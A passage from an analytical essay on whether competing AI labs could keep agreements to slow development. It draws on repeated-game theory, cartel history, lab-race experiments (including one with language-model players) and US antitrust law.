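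The first large result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked on it for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

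This assessment indicates roughly how well outsiders could police an agreement. If Anthropic had promised in October 2025 to keep to its earlier speed, METR's estimate would have come 13 months after the promise. In the pacing example, that would be soon enough only at the highest of the three hazards. Continuous access should shorten the delay, but estimates would still be imprecise, since other reasonable analyses of the benchmark data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish a 10 percent increase from compliance, though not a threefold one.

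The public also has to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could say that it had made redactions at Anthropic's request and say which conclusions depended on them. This arrangement is close to the separation that the older race models recommend, because rivals learn how fast Anthropic is moving without learning how to catch up. It works only if rivals trust METR's judgment, which they cannot check.

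The arrangement is still informal. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), its September announcement of a partnership with the consulting firm, Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. There was also no settled way to pay for them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, which may make it harder for Accenture to criticize Anthropic severely. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but they could do so while giving them much less access than METR has at Anthropic.

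### Checking compute

Labs could instead agree to limit computing power, which has the advantage of depending on physical equipment. Satellite images and power supplies reveal roughly how large a data center is, but not whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers.

Outside estimates of training compute are no substitute for the labs' own figures. Kaplan wrote that such estimates were typically too high for Anthropic's models. If so, a rival relying on them might have accused the company of breaking a limit it had kept, which the cartel model would count as a false alarm. Anthropic could prevent such mistakes by publishing the numbers, but it says compute and training information is too commercially sensitive to share.

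Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check whether a lab is obeying a limit on training without publishing its secrets. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training. The lab would keep a full record of each training run, and inspectors would repeat parts of it to confirm that it produced the stored fingerprints. Inspectors would also track sales of advanced chips, so that a lab could not hide a second data center.

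Even a perfect check of this kind would verify only the amount of compute. Since recent progress has come mostly from better algorithms, a lab could keep to a compute limit while its models improved quickly. An evaluator inside the lab can notice this, but only if the lab or its government allows one in. An agreement that included Chinese labs might have to rely on evidence from chips and data centers, which would leave algorithmic progress largely unchecked.

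## Noise and moves that are hard to classify

Better monitoring would help labs notice a breach sooner, but a lab could still break an agreement by accident or mistake a rival's permitted conduct for a breach. Game theorists call both problems noise. Tit for tat handles noise badly because it retaliates against every apparent defection, whatever the cause.

### One mistake between two reciprocators

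A player makes an error of action when it means to cooperate but defects. For example, a lab's engineers might start a training run that its leaders had agreed to postpone. A player makes an error of perception when it mistakes the other player's cooperation for defection, as a lab might if it overestimated the computing power behind a rival's model.

Suppose two players, A and B, both use tit for tat, and A defects by accident in round 3. C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

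| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | C | D (error) | C | D | C | D |
| B | C | C | C | D | C | D | C |

B retaliates in round 4, and A retaliates for that in round 5. If A had cooperated in round 3 and B had misread the move, both would play the same way from round 4 on, but each would believe that the other had defected first.

While they alternate, each player averages (T + S)/2 = 2.5 points a round. Another error ends the alternation. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates by mistake, mutual cooperation returns. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect until there is yet another error. These two errors are equally likely, so in the long run the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. The average payoff is

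(T + R + P + S)/4 = (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25.

Per Molander derived this result in 1985. Two players who chose every move by tossing a coin would earn the same. *Another side of Tit For Tat. Verifying an article from the 1980s* (Glynatsi, 2017) confirmed Molander's result by simulating 500-round matches at different error rates.

Rarer errors delay the decline but do not raise the long-run average. Two labs that play only eight rounds have a 15 percent chance of making at least one error if each move has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, and an 81 percent chance if each move has a 10 percent chance. How much noise matters to labs therefore depends mainly on how often they would make moves and how often they would misread them, which nobody has measured.

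### Three ways to recover

Generous tit for tat cooperates after cooperation, but it also forgives a defection with some probability g. The higher g is, the sooner an accidental feud ends, but the more the other player can gain by defecting on purpose. For very patient players, there are two limits on g:

- A player who defects once gains T − R. In the next round it loses R − S, unless the other forgives it. This doesn't pay if g is at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), which is 1/3.
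- A player who always defects averages gT + (1 − g)P. This is no better than R if g is at most (R − P)/(T − P), which is 1/2.

The highest safe rate is the smaller of the two, which is 1/3. At that rate, an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average before one player forgives. With a 1 percent error rate, two players who forgive at this rate average about 2.97 points a round, compared with 2.25 for strict tit for tat.

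Forgiveness must be rarer when players are less patient. The first limit becomes 1 − 2/(3δ), which is 26 percent at δ = 0.9 and 5 percent at δ = 0.7. The limit reaches zero at δ = 2/3, the threshold for tit for tat itself.

A contrite player that defects by accident accepts one retaliation without answering it, and both players then return to cooperation. This doesn't require forgiving deliberate defections, but the players have to agree on who defected first. If B mistakes A's cooperation for defection, A sees B's retaliation as unprovoked and retaliates in turn, so the two alternate defections as they would under ordinary tit for tat.

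Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round, so when both players use it, an accidental defection leads to just one round of mutual defection. They also recover from a misreading, and neither has to know who was at fault. But a deliberate defector gains 2 points and then loses 2 in the next round, so with the standard payoffs a single defection raises the defector's total discounted payoff at any δ below 1. If T were 4 instead of 5, the strategy could sustain cooperation at any δ of at least 1/2. It also does badly against a constant defector, because it cooperates every second round.

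### How the repairs performed

Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod compared all three in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995). They used the entries from Axelrod's second tournament, with a 1 percent chance that any move would be reversed. Generous tit for tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit for tat was even better once the others had adapted. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust. All the errors in the study were errors of action, the only kind that contrition can repair, so the result overstates how useful contrition would be to labs that misread each other.

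In Knight and colleagues' rerun of the same field, a 1 percent error rate reduced cooperation from 75 to 65 percent of moves. The new winner cooperated on 61 percent of its moves and tit for tat on 70 percent. Borufsen's variant, which can break out of alternating retaliation, came tenth. Knight and colleagues caution that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would probably have written more forgiving programs if they had expected errors.

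Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber studied how people cope with noise in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012). In the main treatments, each intended move had a one in eight chance of being switched to its opposite, and each round had a seven in eight chance of being followed by another. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one. When cooperating gave the partner 1.5 times what it cost, no cooperative equilibrium existed, and people cooperated about a third of the time. When it gave 2.5 or 4 times the cost, they cooperated about 60 percent of the time.

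The successful strategies in the treatments that allowed cooperation were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate against a first defection. Many were also forgiving, meaning they tried to return to cooperation after punishing a defection. This is encouraging for labs, because people found workable strategies even though errors were frequent. But the 384 subjects knew the error rate, practiced with many partners and could lose only small sums.

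### What forgiveness costs

A player that knows its rival will excuse some defections can defect on purpose and call it an accident. Against tit for two tats, for example, it can defect every other round and average 4 points instead of the 3 it would get by always cooperating. Generous tit for tat is harder to exploit because it forgives at random, so the defector can't predict which defections will go unpunished.

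Forgiveness becomes much more expensive if a defection has lasting effects. Suppose that each one also gives the defector v extra points in every later round, perhaps because it keeps a lead in research. At δ = 0.9, a single defection is then worth 2 + 9v points, and the expected retaliation costs 2.7(1 − g). Deterrence therefore requires

g ≤ 1 − (2 + 9v)/2.7.

| Lasting gain per round (v) | Highest safe rate of forgiveness |
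|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| 0.02 | 19% |
| 0.05 | 9% |
| 0.08 or more | None |

A permanent gain of 0.08 points is less than 3 percent of the reward for mutual cooperation, but it is enough to make even strict tit for tat too lenient. Labs can be patient when a competitor publishes a thin safety report, because they can match it and it gives the competitor no lasting lead. They have much less room for patience with an oversized training run, which can give a lasting lead, even though its cause may be just as uncertain.

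### The dispute over perplexity

In the models, every move is either cooperation or defection. Labs would first have to decide which moves count as cooperation and which as defection, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about how to decide this.

The disagreement concerned perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that consistently gives the correct next piece of text a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called pretraining loss, which measures what a model has learned in pretraining, the first stage of its training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own figures and proposed perplexity as a basis for shared safety standards. He wanted developers to commit to limits that they would not cross until they could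 understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". The proposal left out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

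Kaplan (2026) replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the data and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

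| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. A lab that built o3 under such a limit would have kept its promise, but a rival watching its capabilities might have concluded that the lab had cheated.

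Kaplan also argued that the measure is easy to game. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), he thinks a lab could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. He also worried that a limit on pretraining alone would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behavior.

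Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick easily. But if a lab changed how it splits text into pieces, or trained its model to predict several pieces at once, even a well-informed auditor might not be able to tell whether it was gaming the limit, because both changes can have legitimate purposes.

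Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, as long as a reasonable third party adjudicates it. They expect auditors to notice the worst abuses and labs to improve the standard over time. Their larger concern is that labs would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, so a lab that later broke the limit could very quickly get to where it would have been without it. In the terms used above, v would grow the longer the limit lasted, and the labs would have to become less and less forgiving.

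Evidence suggests that a perplexity limit would slow progress without stopping it. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. At a given perplexity, their capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best such models overall. If leading labs' models behave similarly, a limit could at most roughly halve the rate of progress, and a lab that obeyed it would still improve noticeably every year. The slowdown might be smaller, since labs under a limit would put more effort into the methods it allows.

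### Using several measures at once

Besides loss, Kaplan proposed tracking a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A lab would find it harder to game all four measures than loss alone, but using more measures also raises the chance of a false alarm.

Suppose each measure has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm and a 50 percent chance of detecting a real breach, independently of the others. The earlier formula for cooperation under false alarms, 3 − 2e/(d − e), then gives these results:

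| Labs retaliate when | False alarm (e) | Breach detected (d) | Best average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone raises an alarm | 5% | 50% | 2.78 |
| Any of the four does | 19% | 94% | 2.51 |
| At least two of the four do | 1.4% | 69% | 2.96 |

Adding measures makes mistaken retaliation more likely if any single alarm triggers it, and less likely if the labs wait for a second alarm. Waiting helps less if the measures tend to produce false alarms together. A legitimate breakthrough could cause this, because a better training algorithm might lower loss, raise capability and speed up research at once.

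### What a sudden gain reveals

OpenAI's figures contain a jump of this kind. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

AI-assisted research could have caused the jump, but there is a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it already had. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this account. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve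 may be an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Benchmark scores are open to the same dispute. OpenAI's rate of improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* asks whether the cause could instead be the same large-scale reinforcement learning that had sped up OpenAI a year earlier.

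Whether a capability gain is a breach depends on its cause. Using more computing power would break a limit on compute but not a limit on research by AI agents, and a better algorithm discovered by people might break neither. Epoch AI separates the contributions of compute and software by combining capability trends with data on how much compute each model used. Rivals usually have only rough estimates of how much compute each other's models used.

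A lab that retaliated against every sudden gain would often punish an honest rival. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 percent chance its rival is cheating, that cheating produces a visible jump half the time, and that an honest lab makes such a jump 15 percent of the time. After seeing a jump, it should put the chance of cheating at only 27 percent. It would do better to ask for an explanation before retaliating, provided the delay doesn't let a cheater gain a lasting lead.

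The rival would have to be able to check the explanation. Contrition also depends on this, because a lab that admits to an accidental breach and delays its next training run restores cooperation only if both sides accept that the delay settles the matter. The two labs could agree in advance on who investigates a disputed gain, how long the investigation may take and what penalty follows an honest mistake.

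## The number of labs and the gaps between them

Most of the results so far describe two equally matched players. At least five American companies and several Chinese ones are building highly capable AI models, and some are months behind others. Both the number of labs and the gaps between them make reciprocity harder to sustain.

### Why reciprocity weakens in groups

In a two-player game, a player can retaliate against a defector without hurting anyone else, but a lab that resumes racing because one of its four rivals broke an agreement also races against the three that kept it.

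Suppose five labs play the standard game. In each round, a lab makes one move against all its rivals and earns the average of its payoffs against them. If everyone races, each lab earns 1 point. The table shows what happens when some labs hold back and the rest always race. The minimum δ is calculated on the assumption that if one more lab starts racing, the others will race forever.

| Labs holding back | Each of them earns | One of them would earn by racing | Minimum δ |
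|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 4.00 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.00 | None |

If one lab races, the other four each earn 2.25 points by continuing to hold back and only 1 point by retaliating, so they may prefer to tolerate the racing. But the racing lab earns 5 points, so if all the labs know that the group will tolerate one defector, each will want to be the one that defects.

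In *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups* (1988), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modeled players who cooperate as long as enough of the others did so in the previous round. They showed that the conditions under which such reciprocity can evolve become extremely restrictive as groups grow. Defectors prosper among players who tolerate them. Players who insist on full cooperation can persist once they are common, but while they are rare they are almost never in a group made up entirely of their own kind.

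Labs would face a similar problem of trust. Suppose that each rival either plays a group version of grim trigger, with probability p, or always races, and that the rivals choose independently. At δ = 0.9, a lab that holds back in the first round gives up 1 + p points on average. It then gains 2 points in every later round, worth 18 in total, but only if all n − 1 rivals are holding back too. Restraint is therefore worthwhile when

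18pⁿ⁻¹ ≥ 1 + p.

| Number of labs (n) | Required chance that each rival will reciprocate (p) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 77% |

The required chance depends heavily on the assumption that the rivals choose independently. If they would all make the same choice, it is 6 percent however many rivals there are. A joint announcement could therefore help a large group much more than separate promises would.

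### Experimental markets and real cartels

Economists have tested how the number of firms affects collusion in Cournot markets, where each firm decides how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The firms earn most if they all restrict output, but each can gain by producing more. *Two are few and four are many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) found that collusion was common with two firms and rare with four or more.

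More time does not seem to make larger groups cooperate. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran similar markets for 1,200 periods. Pairs of firms gradually became more collusive, but none of the four-firm markets became permanently collusive, and their average output stayed above the level that self-interested firms would choose in a single round. Labs may do somewhat better because they can talk to each other. Firms could not communicate in several of the experiments reviewed in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* that found less collusion with more firms.

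One reason that numbers matter is that the gain from cheating grows relative to each firm's share. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, give the standard argument. If n firms split a monopoly profit equally, each gets 1/n of it in every round. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole profit once and nothing after that. Cooperation therefore requires 1/[n(1 − δ)] ≥ 1, or

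δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The minimum δ is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. A lab that broke a slowdown would probably not win every customer at once, so these figures are upper bounds for competition between labs.

Real cartels often last longer than this reasoning might suggest. Across the studies that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed, cartels lasted about five years on average, but they fell into two groups. Many collapsed within a year, while others lasted for five to ten years and a few for decades. Cheating destroyed some, but more often cartels ended because new competitors entered or because members failed to renegotiate the agreement when conditions changed.

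Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted. On average, the cartels lasted 8.1 years and had 7.4 members. Many of the larger ones relied on a trade association, which suggests that organization can partly offset the difficulty of coordinating many members. The sample includes only convicted cartels, and those that collapse quickly often escape prosecutors' notice, so the average duration may be too high.

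About a third of these cartels compensated members whose sales fell short of their agreed share, and those cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against cheating were more likely to break up. Cartels already in trouble have more reason to retaliate, so this doesn't show that retaliation is harmful. But the results suggest that agreements last when members have little need to punish each other.

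The vitamin B6 cartel shows how outsiders can end an agreement that its members still want. High prices made entry attractive, and Chinese producers raised their share of the world market from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993. By 1994 the members had decided the cartel was no longer viable. A slowdown in AI could also make entry attractive, because customers would be waiting for better models, but a newcomer would first have to catch up with the labs that had slowed down.

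### Counting the competitors

Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (September 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as the top four American AI companies. It omits Meta, which Artificial Analysis ranked third that month, so five is a reasonable count of the American labs at or near the frontier.

Chinese developers are further behind. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) puts the American lead at about four to eight months. It estimates that Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much of their progress comes from training on American models' outputs and using algorithms discovered in the United States. If so, they would advance during that year at between a third and two-thirds of the current American pace. A slowdown by American labs would therefore slow their Chinese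 rivals too, even without an agreement.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it harder to count the competitors. Their developers could join an agreement, but they cannot withdraw a model they have already released. New competitors can also build on such a model instead of starting from nothing.

The need for computing power limits how many of those competitors can reach the frontier. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) estimated that in early 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in a dataset of large AI clusters, and China about 15 percent. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's clusters. The most likely entrants are companies that already own large data centers, such as Microsoft and Amazon, or groups of researchers who can persuade such companies to back them. Those researchers may come from an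 established lab's own staff, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

### Who has to take part

An agreement doesn't have to include everyone on this list. If the danger comes from the most capable model, as in Fudenberg and Koh's work, the agreement only has to include the labs that could overtake the others while it lasts. If the AI Futures Project's estimates are right, American labs could delay their releases by three months for extra testing without Chinese participation, but a two-year pause would require it.

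More of the labs matter if the danger is misuse of any model above a certain level of capability, because every developer that reaches that level adds to the risk, even if it gets there long after the leaders. Restraint by the leaders would give more time to prepare but would not prevent the misuse.

A variant of the five-lab calculation shows how much an outsider weakens an agreement. Suppose that three frontier labs hold back while an outsider always races, and that competition from the outsider matters w times as much as competition from one of the three. The labs can sustain restraint among themselves when

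δ ≥ (4 + w)/8.

If the outsider is too far behind to matter (w = 0), the threshold for δ stays at 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.53 if the outsider matters a quarter as much as a frontier lab (w = 0.25), and to 0.63 if it is an equal competitor (w = 1). If the outsider matters at least four times as much as a frontier lab (w ≥ 4), no δ is high enough to sustain cooperation.

During a long slowdown, w rises as the outsider catches up. If the frontier labs could predict when restraint would stop being worthwhile, the agreement might unravel backward from that date.

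The AI Futures Project argues that even a temporary slowdown would reduce the risk substantially, and that the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. It adds that racing ahead might let China steal the most dangerous capabilities soon after an American lab developed them, while a slowdown that gave labs time to improve their security could leave the United States with a larger lead.

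The same reasoning applies less well to a permanent halt. Martin describes a collective fatalism in the industry, a belief that if someone can invent a technology, someone eventually will. A lab that believes this may accept a limited slowdown but has little reason to give up its lead forever.

### An experiment with leaders and laggards

Fernández Domingos and Han studied what people do when one competitor can get ahead of another. Their two-player race lasted nine rounds on average and had no announced end. A Safe move advanced a player by one step and an Unsafe move by 1.5 steps. An Unsafe move also earned more points than a Safe one, 2.4 instead of 1 when the other player chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 when the other player chose Unsafe.

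The player who had gone further when the race ended won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of the winner's moves that had been Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game. A player who lost outright could not suffer a setback.

We can use these rules to calculate a player's expected total earnings if both players make the same choice in every round.

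| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At a risk level of 10 percent this is a deadlock, and at 60 or 90 percent it looks like a stag hunt. But players could also mix Safe and Unsafe moves. In a nine-round race against someone who always played Safe, a single Unsafe move was enough to win. Even at the highest risk level, that move carried only a 10 percent chance of a setback and raised the expected total from 59 to about 99. Players were therefore tempted to edge ahead at every risk level.

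This may help explain why raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent had no clear effect, contrary to the researchers' main preregistered hypothesis. After the first round, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both versions. A second preregistered hypothesis, that people who took bigger gambles in a separate task would play differently in the race, failed too. The researchers later added a version with a maximum risk of 10 percent, in which people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. This was significantly more often than in the other two versions in a direct comparison, but not in regressions that controlled for other factors.

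The findings about rivalry come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by the 338 participants. The odds of an Unsafe move were about 2.3 times as high when the opponent had just made one. This association held in every version of the analysis that included it and resembles the reciprocity of tit for tat.

The evidence that falling behind encourages unsafe play is much weaker, although the paper's title features it. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 26 percent lower for each step that player was ahead. That result was only just statistically significant, and lost significance when the analysis left out each player's first move. After a player's own Unsafe move, a larger lead was associated with higher odds of choosing Unsafe again. In a simpler analysis that did not separate these cases, players who were ahead were,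 if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because players got ahead by making Unsafe moves. The experiment always involved two competitors and never varied the strength of the competition, so it cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. The participants were recruited from an online platform and played for a few pounds. Their risks harmed only themselves, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

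### Language models as competitors

A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026), put seven AI models in the same race, compared them with the human players, and extended the race to as many as five companies. In the first five rounds of two-player races, the models' average rate of Unsafe moves ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. People averaged 56 percent. Individual people also varied far more than separate runs of the same model did.

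The results for larger groups come from only two small OpenAI models, in 180 races.

| Model | Three companies | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% Unsafe | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% Unsafe | 87% | 84% |

Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of companies. This is weak evidence that the number doesn't matter, because adding companies also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, and the experiment had no matched two-company races for comparison.

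Race position had no consistent effect. With neutral instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the instructions described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker, those rates were 50 and 63 percent. Pham and colleagues suggest that the leaders' rate was higher in this case because frequent Unsafe moves had put them in the lead.

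The models may not have understood the race well enough for their choices to count as strategy. When tested, one small open-weight model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The follow-up is more useful as a warning about simulating competitors with language models than as evidence about labs.

### When laggards give up and when they leapfrog

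The economic theory of patent races gives clearer predictions about unequal competitors. In a patent race, firms spend money on research and only the first to succeed gets the prize. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that even a small lead can end such a race. If the leader can always match the laggard's effort and stay ahead, the laggard has no chance of winning and gives up, and the leader can then slow down. If the laggard can leapfrog the leader, either with a single discovery or by overtaking before the leader notices, both keep racing hard.

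Christopher Harris and John Vickers reached a related result in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). In their model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best released models are nearly level, which is when this theory predicts the most intense competition.

The theory is compatible with the idea that laggards take more risks. Research costs money whether or not it succeeds, so a laggard with little hope has reason to stop. In the experiment, by contrast, a losing player gave up nothing by playing Unsafe. A laggard will gamble when it has little to lose and a long shot is its only way to win. A lab close to bankruptcy might see skipping safety tests as such a gamble, whereas a lab that earns good money in third place has more to lose.

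Leaders and laggards also want different things from an agreement. If every lab must slow down by the same proportion, the ranking stays the same, which suits the leader. A ceiling on capability lets laggards keep developing until they reach it, so the leader loses its advantage. The public positions of lab heads don't always follow this pattern. Meta and xAI were both behind Anthropic and OpenAI in the September ranking, but Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown and Musk supported one.

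Compensation could make both labs willing to cooperate, as it did in some cartels. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 points a round to the leader and 2 to the laggard, while the other standard payoffs stay the same. Under grim trigger, the leader will cooperate if its δ is at least 0.25, but the laggard needs a δ of at least 0.75. If δ is 0.6 for both, the laggard will break the agreement. A transfer of between 0.6 and 1.4 points a round from the leader would keep both in it, provided the transfer stops after a breach. The leader could transfer money or computing power, or give the laggard access to its models.

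## Agreements between labs and antitrust law

Unlike the programs in Axelrod's tournaments, companies can talk to each other and sign contracts, which helps with some of the problems described so far. But competitors who discuss how fast to develop their products may break antitrust law, and the risk grows as their agreement gets stronger.

### What talk can and cannot add

A repeated game usually has many equilibria, including permanent mutual defection, and talking can help players settle on a better one. With the standard payoffs and a δ of 0.6, a lab should hold back only if it is at least 50 percent sure that its rival is playing grim trigger, so a promise that raises its confidence from 30 to 60 percent changes its decision. Talking also lets labs agree in advance on what counts as a breach. They may otherwise disagree, as the dispute over perplexity shows.

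At δ = 0.4, promises alone cannot sustain the agreement. A lab that always keeps to the agreement earns 3/(1 − 0.4) = 5 points. A lab that breaks it earns 5 + 0.4/(1 − 0.4) = 5.67 points, even if its rival would otherwise have kept to it forever. Each lab can work out that the other would gain by breaking the agreement, so neither has reason to believe the other's promise.

Experiments show that talking can help players coordinate when keeping a promise is in their interest. In 1992, Russell Cooper and colleagues had people play one-round stag hunts. Pairs who could not talk nearly always ended up in the worse equilibrium. When both players could first make non-binding announcements of their plans, they nearly always reached the better one.

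Communication also helps players cooperate when they are tempted to cheat, provided they can retaliate. Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann (2012) compared price competition among two to eight firms with and without communication. Communication raised profits at every group size, and medium-sized groups gained most. Groups kept colluding after they could no longer communicate. In a 2014 experiment by David Cooper and Kai-Uwe Kühn, credible threats to punish cheating worked better than any other kind of message, though promises to cooperate also helped. OpenAI's perplexity proposal contained such a promise but no threat, since it didn't specify what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

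Antonio Arechar and colleagues (2017) let people make nonbinding announcements of their intended moves in repeated games where some moves went wrong by accident. Most people announced their moves honestly. Communication increased cooperation when the returns to cooperating were high, but reduced it when they were low.

An enforceable contract can do more, because it changes the payoffs. At δ = 0.4, a lab gains 0.67 points by breaking the agreement, so a penalty of that size would deter it if the lab were certain to pay. If the lab had only a one in three chance of having to pay, the penalty would need to be 2 points.

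### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering the reasons for them. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

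Courts may not accept safety as a defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might treat catastrophic risks from AI differently, but a lab would have to risk years of litigation to find out. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not.

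The antitrust risk depends on the form of the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop work on it and other labs should stop work on similar models until the danger is dealt with. Felstead compares several versions of this scheme.

| Form of the pause | What holds a lab to it | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
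| Each lab signs a contract with the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | The contract with the auditor | Intermediate |
| The labs sign an agreement with each other | The terms of the agreement | High |

Commitments, notification, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to last, but Felstead points out that a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an agreement exists. Courts generally refuse to enforce an illegal restraint of trade, so they probably wouldn't enforce a penalty clause in an unlawful pause.

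Legal risk also makes cooperation less attractive. Suppose the risk of lawsuits lowers each lab's payoff by half a point in every round in which it keeps to an agreement, and a lab avoids this loss by breaking the agreement. The reward for mutual restraint falls from 3 to 2.5, and the minimum δ for grim trigger rises from 0.50 to 0.625.

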